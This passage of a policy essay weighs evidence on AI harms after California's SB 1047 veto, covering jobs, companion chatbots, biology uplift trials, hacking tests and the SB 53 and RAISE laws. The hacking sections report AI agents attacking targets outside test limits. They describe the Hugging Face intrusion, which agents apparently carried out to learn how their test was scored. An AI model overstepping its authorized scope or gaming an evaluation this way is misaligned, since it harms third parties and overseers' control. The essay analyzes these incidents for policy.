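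A year later, Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025) reported on a study by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, which compared how quickly Americans' mix of occupations had changed after the arrival of computers, the internet and ChatGPT. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the pace of change was still not much different from that in the earlier periods.

The strongest evidence of an effect on employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll provider, for a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do or help with, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with that in June 2026.

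Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

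Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, and they presented their results as descriptive rather than as proof that AI was the cause. They also reported results that weaken their case. Before adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation had degrees roughly halved this gap, to 9 points. Something else might have been hurting graduates, or AI might affect graduates most because it is good at what they learned in college. The gap was also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, and exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT.

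In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for these impacts in the government's monthly household survey. They reasoned that they would be easiest to find in the summer of 2026, when AI was common at work and a new class had just graduated. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They then calculated a broader rate that included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it had not increased significantly either.

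The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Brynjolfsson and his colleagues counted jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu counted people without work. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager is missing from the programming payroll but is not unemployed. Even in the ADP records, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was only about 2 percent lower than in 2022. So AI may have made some careers harder to enter without causing mass unemployment, and that would still be a loss for the people who had trained for those careers.

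Remote work is the main rival explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. But adjusting for remote work reduced the gap in Brynjolfsson's results only from 18 points to about 15. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment had also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI.

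Studies from other countries have mixed results. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites data from 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in occupations exposed to AI, though not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

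Rost and Stephany's survey shows why it helps to keep forecasts separate. They questioned managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. Among large firms in the information sector, 43 percent expected AI to reduce their hiring of entry-level staff over the next two years. On average, managers also expected to hire fewer experienced workers, though the expected decline was smaller. These plans and guesses deserve some weight because they come from people who make hiring decisions. But managers whose firms were already losing revenue were much more likely to predict cuts, and some of them may have been attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway because of a weak economy.

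In 2024, workforce displacement was more like the harms in SB 1047 than like deepfakes. Experts had reasons to expect it, and the systems that might cause it were improving, but the job losses had not shown up in national data.

### Companion chatbots

Lofgren did not mention harm to people who confide in chatbots, and hardly anyone else in the SB 1047 debate did either. A Belgian newspaper reported in 2023 that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking with a chatbot. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of using Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His death became widely known only when his mother sued the company that October, after Newsom had vetoed the bill.

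Setzer's mother alleged in her Florida suit against Character.AI and Google that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility.

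Court filings show that both boys had long conversations with chatbots about suicide, and some of the quoted messages are disturbing. The settlement in Setzer's case was not a finding of fault, and it did not decide whether he would have lived without the chatbot. That question is hard to answer for any single death, since troubled teenagers may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger.

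The available measurements also don't show how many people chatbots harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate counts people who bring such thoughts to the chatbot, and some of them may have received useful advice.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But the study randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. By 2026 there were documented cases and serious allegations of this harm, but nobody had reliably measured how often chatbots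 cause it.

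## How the evidence for catastrophic harm has changed since 2024

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody had shown that an AI model had contributed to mass casualties or to $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Since then, models have become much better at dangerous tasks in tests, especially hacking, and both people and AI agents have attacked real organizations. The known damage from those attacks is far below the bill's thresholds. One theft in October 2026 was much larger than $500 million, but AI's role in it is unclear.

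Test results, incidents and damage are different kinds of evidence, and one does not establish another. Passing a hacking test does not show that a model has attacked anyone. If a model does carry out an attack, it may do little harm, and AI may play only a small part in a very expensive attack.

### Two studies of biological attack planning

Legislators in 2024 could consult two experiments on uplift, the measured improvement in someone's ability to do a harmful task when they use an AI model. Both came out in January, shortly before Wiener introduced the bill, and tested models from 2023.

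*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise organized for the research institute RAND, in which teams of three played attackers planning to use a biological weapon. Twelve teams worked on four scenarios for seven weeks. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

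The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. With so few teams, a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly tested its safeguards. An extra team experienced with language models joined late and got the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers attributed this mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. They concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

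OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger test of individuals. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point accuracy scale, they averaged 0.88 points higher than the biologists without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than those without it. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

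Critics disputed OpenAI's finding that its results were not statistically significant. OpenAI had corrected for multiple tests, and Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics said the results would have been significant without the correction. Walsh also thought RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their conclusions. RAND had tested planning and OpenAI had tested access to information, but neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon.

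So Lofgren was right that there was little scientific evidence of danger when she wrote her letter. These were probably the best public experiments available, and neither found a clear effect. But they were too small to rule out a moderate one, and Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far existing models were from being useful to an attacker. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a comment in Nature by two RAND researchers and others, urged governments to decide faster which risks mattered most and how to test for them.

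### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the next large experiment, which tested practical work rather than planning. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

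The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Three of the tasks formed the core of the process, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but so few people succeeded in either group that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 out of every 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the interval is compatible with about 16 to 170 succeeding with AI. The models might have seriously hindered novices or more than doubled their success rate, so the result does not show that AI was useless.

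Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that about 19 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. The work turned out to be much harder than they had assumed, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results suggest that AI gave modest help. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the best case, growing human cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis because the planned one had so little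 statistical power, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered result.

Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

Skeptics can fairly argue that a high test score can overstate the danger. By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge, yet they made no clear difference to what beginners achieved in the lab. Participants in the trial also had an easier task than a real attacker would, because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a lab or combine the steps into one project.

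The trial does not measure the danger in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against using it to estimate the worst case. Newer models may make fewer errors, and people may get better at using them. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar trial with that year's models.

The effect of a modest uplift also depends on how many people are already close to succeeding. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 terrorist attacks of the previous 50 years, or about one in 5,800, and more than half of the 36 killed nobody. Making a very rare success 1.4 times as likely would leave it very rare. The same increase would matter more for a group that already had trained biologists and lacked only a few skills.

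### How developers rated their models for biology

Companies have reached more worrying conclusions about biology than those of the trial. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to be classified as high-risk, especially because they might help people with little scientific training. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejected the idea that it could "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but this argument against waiting was one of the main ones the bill's supporters had made.

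A year later, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a report on tests of two new models. The report stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

This is compatible with the laboratory trial, even apart from Mythos 5 being a newer model. Hong and colleagues studied beginners, who often could not tell a good answer from a bad one. They suggested that experts can use a model's advice more effectively because experts can spot mistakes and ask better questions. If so, the danger may grow first among people who already know some biology, rather than among the complete novices usually imagined in public debate.

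Anthropic's statement also addresses nearly the same question that SB 1047 would have made developers answer, which was whether a model could materially enable a critical harm. But a company's rating is its own judgment of its product, based on tests that outsiders usually cannot repeat in full. A rating for a model without safeguards describes what a thief or a rogue employee might get, while ordinary customers use a version that refuses many requests.

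### Tests of hacking

The evidence on hacking has changed much more than the evidence on biology. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for dangerous capabilities and a "Critical" level above it. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time, applying the level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

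OpenAI used "Critical" to describe what Astra could do, whereas SB 1047 used "critical harm" to refer to deaths or damage. A model can be Critical in OpenAI's sense for years without causing a critical harm.

Before Astra's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute also tested it on simulated computer networks with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. The testers had not asked for this attack, and its targets were outside the limits they had set. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

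Since the institute is independent of OpenAI, these figures are better evidence than the company's own rating. They also resemble the "trajectory analysis" that Newsom wanted, because they compare successive models on the same test. They suggest two dangers, since the model could carry out the attack and did so without instructions. But all the targets were simulated, and a real company might notice the intrusion and stop it. The percentages also don't measure how much damage a successful attack would do.

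*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research on the kind of infrastructure SB 1047 was meant to protect. In August 2026, American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to look for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Some of the flaws they found had gone unnoticed for more than ten years, according to *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a summary of a Financial Times analysis in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

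Finding a flaw helps defenders if they can fix it before an attacker uses it, but a rushed fix can also do harm. Adevărul reports that US officials linked rushed software updates to outages that hit Microsoft services, American air traffic and an internal network of the National Security Agency. Such an outage could be very expensive even without an attacker, and SB 1047's clause on cyberattacks would probably not have covered it.

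### Attacks on real organizations

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate their losses, so outsiders could not assess the harm.

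Anthropic had forecast this kind of misuse in 2024, though the forecast was easy to satisfy because "serious misuse" is vague and Anthropic had set no final date. Still, people who had called such misuse a fantasy were wrong about hacking.

The intrusion into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 was stranger because no human attacker was involved. A week later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills, in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The testing nonprofit METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

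Hugging Face was the confirmed victim, and no public account of the attack reports deaths or losses anywhere near $500 million. Soon after the intrusion became public, Anthropic disclosed smaller incidents in which its models had also broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July.

These cases bear most directly on SB 1047's autonomy clause, which covered crimes a model commits with limited human oversight. By the summer of 2026, models had broken into other companies' computers on their own, which would ordinarily be a crime if a person did it deliberately. The break-ins have not caused the damage that the clause also required. In 2024, the clause was the easiest part of the definition to mock, and it drew comparisons to HAL. Unlike HAL, these agents were apparently trying to do well on a test and showed no sign of wanting to harm anyone.

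Most cybercrime still looks more ordinary. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025, and roughly 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. The company's head of research said that not all of the cases involved AI, and that none of the incidents his team analyzed was a fully automated attack run by AI, Adevărul reports. The increase also began before AI tools were common. Other experts put more of the blame on AI. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers who have become "AI agent babysitters" while models attack websites. Both accounts may be right, because an attack is not fully automated if a hacker supervises the agents.

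Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, thinks talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the AI-assisted crime already under way, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*. He was speaking after Anthropic's chief executive warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. Lee's argument is another version of the distraction hypothesis, but here the present harm and the feared catastrophe are both cyberattacks. The measures that protect a water company against a criminal with a chatbot would also help protect it against a swarm of agents, so these two concerns compete less than concerns about weapons and hiring discrimination might.

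### Supermarket freezers

Attacks on infrastructure do not require advanced AI. In October 2026, hackers took control of refrigeration systems at hundreds of French supermarkets, and some units caught fire. On 2 November, a second wave hit shops in at least six European countries. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* reports that investigators had not said whether AI was involved. The head of France's cybersecurity agency blamed weak passwords and equipment left open to the internet.

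The losses were small compared with the bill's $500 million threshold. Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again* put the cost of the second wave in the millions. One Belgian butcher estimated that he lost about €15,000 worth of meat, according to The Korea Times' *New cyberattack on supermarket fridges sweeps across Europe* (2026). At that rate, the attackers would have had to spoil the stock of roughly 30,000 shops to reach the threshold.

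The episode is therefore weak evidence about AI, but it shows how poorly some essential systems are protected. If simple methods can reach hundreds of shops, a model may add little to an attack on such easy targets. It could add more if it let people with no technical skill carry out such attacks, or let one group attack thousands of sites at once. Investigators would have to show that a model did this in a particular case before anyone could count the case as harm from AI.

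### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was over 12 times the bill's threshold. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), which left about $3.45 billion. Binance also replenished 98 percent of the affected assets, so most of the loss fell on the company rather than its customers. The FBI linked the theft to North Korea, and the sister of the country's leader called that claim a "grave political provocation".

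On 30 October, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence AI had been involved in the hack. Four days later, Binance said in its own findings that the attackers had used one of its internal AI tools to gain control of two engineers' computers.

The first report was accurate when it appeared, but "no evidence" meant only that investigators had found none so far. Many companies never publish a detailed account of a break-in, so AI's role in some attacks will probably stay unknown. It is also possible to overstate AI's role. The tool belonged to Binance, and the attackers had broken into an employee's computer before they used it. They may have used it much as they would a stolen password, to reach other machines. The Block's account does not identify the model behind the tool or explain how much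 the attackers depended on it.

Size alone would not have made the theft a critical harm under SB 1047. It is unclear whether a covered model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it. A court might well have decided that a cryptocurrency exchange was not critical infrastructure, since few Californians would be in danger if it closed. It is also unclear whether stolen money counts as "damage", since it was transferred rather than destroyed. The table compares the main incidents with the clause of the bill that fits each best.

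| Incident | Closest clause | What is missing or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Cyberattack | Damage of $500 million, and attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Autonomy | Damage of $500 million |
| Freezer attacks, October and November 2026 | Cyberattack | Damage of $500 million, and any role for AI |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Cyberattack | Critical infrastructure, and a model that conducted the attack or gave precise instructions |

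No incident reported by early November 2026 clearly met every part of the definition, and no known AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack had caused mass casualties. The incidents fell short in different ways. The models at Hugging Face acted autonomously but did limited damage, while the loss at Binance was enormous but people ran the operation. An attack that combined that autonomy with a loss on that scale would meet most of the definition, and is now easy to imagine.

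### Are the harms still hypothetical?

By late 2026 no such catastrophe had happened, so the word "hypothetical" in Lofgren's phrase "hypothetical rather than demonstrable" was still accurate in that sense.

The risk of cyberattacks by AI models is now "demonstrable," to use her word, and can no longer defensibly be called speculative. Researchers can show a model completing an attack on a simulated network, and two companies have admitted that their models broke into real ones. The full size of the risk has not yet been demonstrated.

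The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. It consists of one good trial, whose results are compatible with a wide range of effects, and companies' ratings, which outsiders mostly have to take on trust. Since the RAND exercise, Anthropic has come to believe that its model can significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the best public measurement has not confirmed a large effect on beginners. Legislators should therefore not treat the two dangers as equally well supported.

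### Judging a 2024 decision by later evidence

Later events can more easily show whether a prediction was right than whether a decision was reasonable, because the people who made the decision did not know what would happen. For example, driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely.

The lack of a catastrophe since the veto is therefore poor evidence that Newsom was right. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack is one in 1,000, the lower of the two invented estimates, the chance of two years without one is 99.8 percent. If it is one in 50, the higher estimate, the chance is about 96 percent. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely in September 2024 should have lowered the probability of the higher one only from 50 to about 49 percent by September 2026.

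Test results are more informative, because they would have looked very different if progress had stalled. In 2024, Wiener relied mostly on expert opinion that dangerous abilities were coming. That opinion turned out to be good for hacking, which is a reason to take the same experts more seriously about biology, but only somewhat, because software can test an attack thousands of times an hour, whereas cells grow slowly and beginners need practice at lab work.

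Critics who said in 2024 that the published evidence was thin were also right, and later events don't change that. Any who took thin evidence as a sign that the danger was small were mistaken. Newsom did not make that mistake, and measurements of the kind he asked for have since become more alarming, at least for cyberattacks.

This evidence does not show that SB 1047 would have worked. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test, and the bill allowed developers to keep testing a model even when it was too dangerous to release. The bill's requirements that developers secure a model and be able to shut it down might have helped, but OpenAI already had its own reasons to keep its agents under control. Someone can accept that the bill's supporters foresaw the danger and still think they chose the wrong remedy.

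## Which rules can be justified while the evidence is thin

Legislators can assess a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe without knowing exactly how likely the catastrophe is, if they can estimate how much the rule would have to reduce that likelihood to justify its cost. Consider a hypothetical rule that costs $50 million a year. If it guards against a loss of $500 million, the lowest figure in SB 1047's definition of critical harm, it must cut the yearly probability of that loss by 10 percentage points to break even. If the loss is $100 billion, a cut of 0.05 percentage points is enough.

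If a rule cost $50 million a year and prevented every attack that would cause a $500 million loss, it would break even only if the chance of such an attack was at least 10 percent a year. If it prevented only one in ten, the attack would have to be certain every year. Against a $100 billion loss, the same imperfect rule would need a yearly chance of only 0.5 percent. Supporters of an expensive rule therefore have to show that losses could be far above $500 million. If the rule cost $5 million a year, each of these break-even chances would be a tenth as high.

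### What the calculation leaves out

The reduction in probability is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose one expert thinks the rule would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.001 percentage points, and another thinks 0.5 percentage points. The rule would prevent $1 million in expected losses a year by the first estimate and $500 million by the second. The average is about $250 million, five times the rule's cost, but almost all of it comes from the second estimate, so someone who has no reason to trust that expert has no reason to accept the average.

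The $50 million covers only compliance. If the rule also delays useful products worth $200 million a year, it costs $250 million in all. It would then have to cut the probability of the smaller loss by 50 percentage points, or of the larger one by 0.25 percentage points.

Counting deaths has the opposite effect. If the $500 million attack also killed 1,000 people, and legislators valued each life at $10 million, the total loss would be $10.5 billion. The break-even reduction would fall from 10 points to about 0.5.

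The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Suppose there is an even chance that a danger is real, and researchers will find out within a year. The rule still costs $50 million a year, and it prevents $150 million in losses a year if the danger is real. Acting now therefore prevents an average of $75 million in losses in the first year, for a net gain of $25 million. But if setting up the rule also costs an unrecoverable $100 million, waiting is better. A legislature that waits pays the set-up cost only if the danger proves real, which saves $50 million on average, more than the $25 million it gives up.

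This example assumes that the evidence will emerge whether or not the legislature acts. If developers hold most of it and have no duty to share it, a legislature could wait a year and learn very little while people remained exposed to the danger.

### Three kinds of rule

SB 1047 combined duties to prevent harm, liability after harm, and evidence-seeking rules, which mainly produce information about risk. Legislators need much more evidence in advance to justify some of these than others.

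| Kind of rule | Example in SB 1047 | What legislators need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The danger is substantial, the precaution reduces it, and the benefits exceed the costs |
| Liability after harm | Penalties and damages when a violation leads to death or damage | A court could later establish the cause, and the developer could pay |
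| Evidence-seeking rule | Reports of safety incidents to the Attorney General | The danger is plausible, developers know things that outsiders don't, and someone will use the information |

Under liability rules, legislators don't have to predict how a harm will happen, because a court examines it afterwards. But the court needs good evidence of what the model contributed, which can be hard to get, as AI's unclear role in the Binance theft shows. Liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, because they may cost more than a developer owns.

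Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. In their example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that a poor understanding of a risk may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule. Their distinction doesn't quite match the one in the table, since a duty to guard a model against theft governs how a developer works but mainly prevents harm.

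They use the distinction to defend computing thresholds, which Newsom had criticized in his veto message. A badly chosen threshold does real damage if the law restricts the release of models above it. If the law only requires developers to register those models, the mistake creates some extra paperwork, a burden they call "practically negligible".

Evidence-seeking rules need less evidence to justify them than bans do, but some impose burdens beyond paperwork because the information they collect can be sensitive. In a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, SB 1047's opponents argued that making cloud companies collect personal data from customers would violate privacy and drive customers abroad. When developers report dangerous capabilities to a state office, that office also becomes a target for spies and criminals.

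A legislature can also use different kinds of rules for different dangers. By late 2026, the evidence on hacking could support stricter precautions than the evidence on biological weapons, for which reporting and further trials are easier to justify.

### Measures that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that they think governments could adopt without first settling how large the risks are. Most require developers to document their work. A developer would register its largest models, assess their risks and have an outsider do the same, and would document its security, its computing power and any procedure for shutting a model down. It would publish these documents with redactions and give the authorities full copies. The list also includes government institutes to study AI, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents.

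They expect documentation to change behaviour as well as inform people. They argue that companies currently have a reason not to write about dangers, because a victim's lawyer could use the documents in court. They quote legal advice warning companies about an engineer's email describing a design flaw. If the law required the documents and let courts compare them with those of rival developers, a company with poor records would look worse than its competitors. SB 1047 would have let courts make that comparison.

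As of February 2025, by the authors' count, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15 measures, a government AI institute, while the European Union had adopted nine.

Bommasani and colleagues, in the California Report, recommended similar measures and gave more detail on three of them:

- Outside researchers should have legal protection when they test models for risks. Many companies' terms of service prohibit such research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbor.
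- Whistleblower protection could extend beyond violations of the law, because releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal.
- Developers should have to report harmful events after release, while users could report them voluntarily. The authors cite a system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator to collect confidential reports of safety incidents.

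Aviation investigators can learn from near misses without waiting for a crash. An AI reporting system that counted only disasters would produce almost no evidence until it was too late to prevent the first one.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their list. The first is that it would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to take even the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments, but this answer is weaker for a university or a small company that has made no such promise. The second is that the information would lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen because the evidence had persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not be protected from knowing what it consumes. This reply is convincing if the reports are accurate and legislators can tell a serious incident from a minor one.

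These evidence-seeking measures apply to any kind of AI risk. An incident report could describe a power cut, a biased hiring decision or a chatbot's conversation with a suicidal teenager. In principle, such rules could avoid the choice between present and catastrophic harms that divided people over SB 1047.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, consists mostly of rules for gathering evidence, but they cover only catastrophic harms. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese rules with American and European ones.

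The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
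- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, an incident must involve both the scale of harm and one of these three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the casualties and damage alongside the three kinds of conduct, as if any one of the four were enough.

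The new definition is narrower than SB 1047's in some ways and broader in others. It replaces the undefined "mass casualties" with a number and drops the catch-all clause on harms of comparable severity. A cyberattack no longer has to hit critical infrastructure, but one that human hackers direct closely no longer counts, even if a model carries out much of it. The $600 million in damage from the invented attack on California's power grid would not be enough on its own to qualify. The statute keeps a form of the marginal risk test by excluding information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

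Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations only have to publish basic information at release, such as the model's intended uses. Both groups must report serious incidents.

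| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on release | None allowed while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No limit beyond the developer's own framework |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | The developer states how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
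| Whistleblower protection | Employees of covered developers | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost for a first violation, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, without any need for harm |

SB 53 resembles Anthropic's proposal of July 2024, but without shared liability after a catastrophe.

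According to an earlier committee analysis, the bill originally would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025. For the companies with the heaviest duties, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

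### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, large developers must publish and follow frameworks that "describe in detail" how they will test whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk through misuse or loss of control, and what safeguards they will use. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, as in SB 1047. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

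The version New York's legislature first passed had higher penalties than California's law. The California committee put them at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The committee thought the two bills defined the relevant risks similarly. But Future of Privacy Forum considered New York's liability standard narrower, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

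Both states therefore required developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, but left most decisions about precautions to the companies. Zhang and colleagues note that the federal government generally can't override such state laws without an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order.

### The present-harms objection in 2025

Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 left out present harms would apply to SB 53 as well.

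In 2024 the CCIA coalition called weapons risks "speculative". A year later CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, the main industry opponents quoted in the committee's analysis, made a nearly opposite argument. They objected that SB 53 ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", because its main duties applied only to companies with high revenue. They cited DeepSeek and a warning in the California Report against thresholds based on a developer's size. The committee's long extract from their letter does not mention discrimination or deepfakes.

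The three groups presented this as consistent with their position on SB 1047, and Newsom had also warned about smaller models. But an opponent can't easily call a danger speculative one year and complain the next that a law does too little about it. The groups' new argument also suited large companies, since accepting it would have put the same duties on their smaller rivals. The argument is sound if a cheap model can be as dangerous as an expensive one. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

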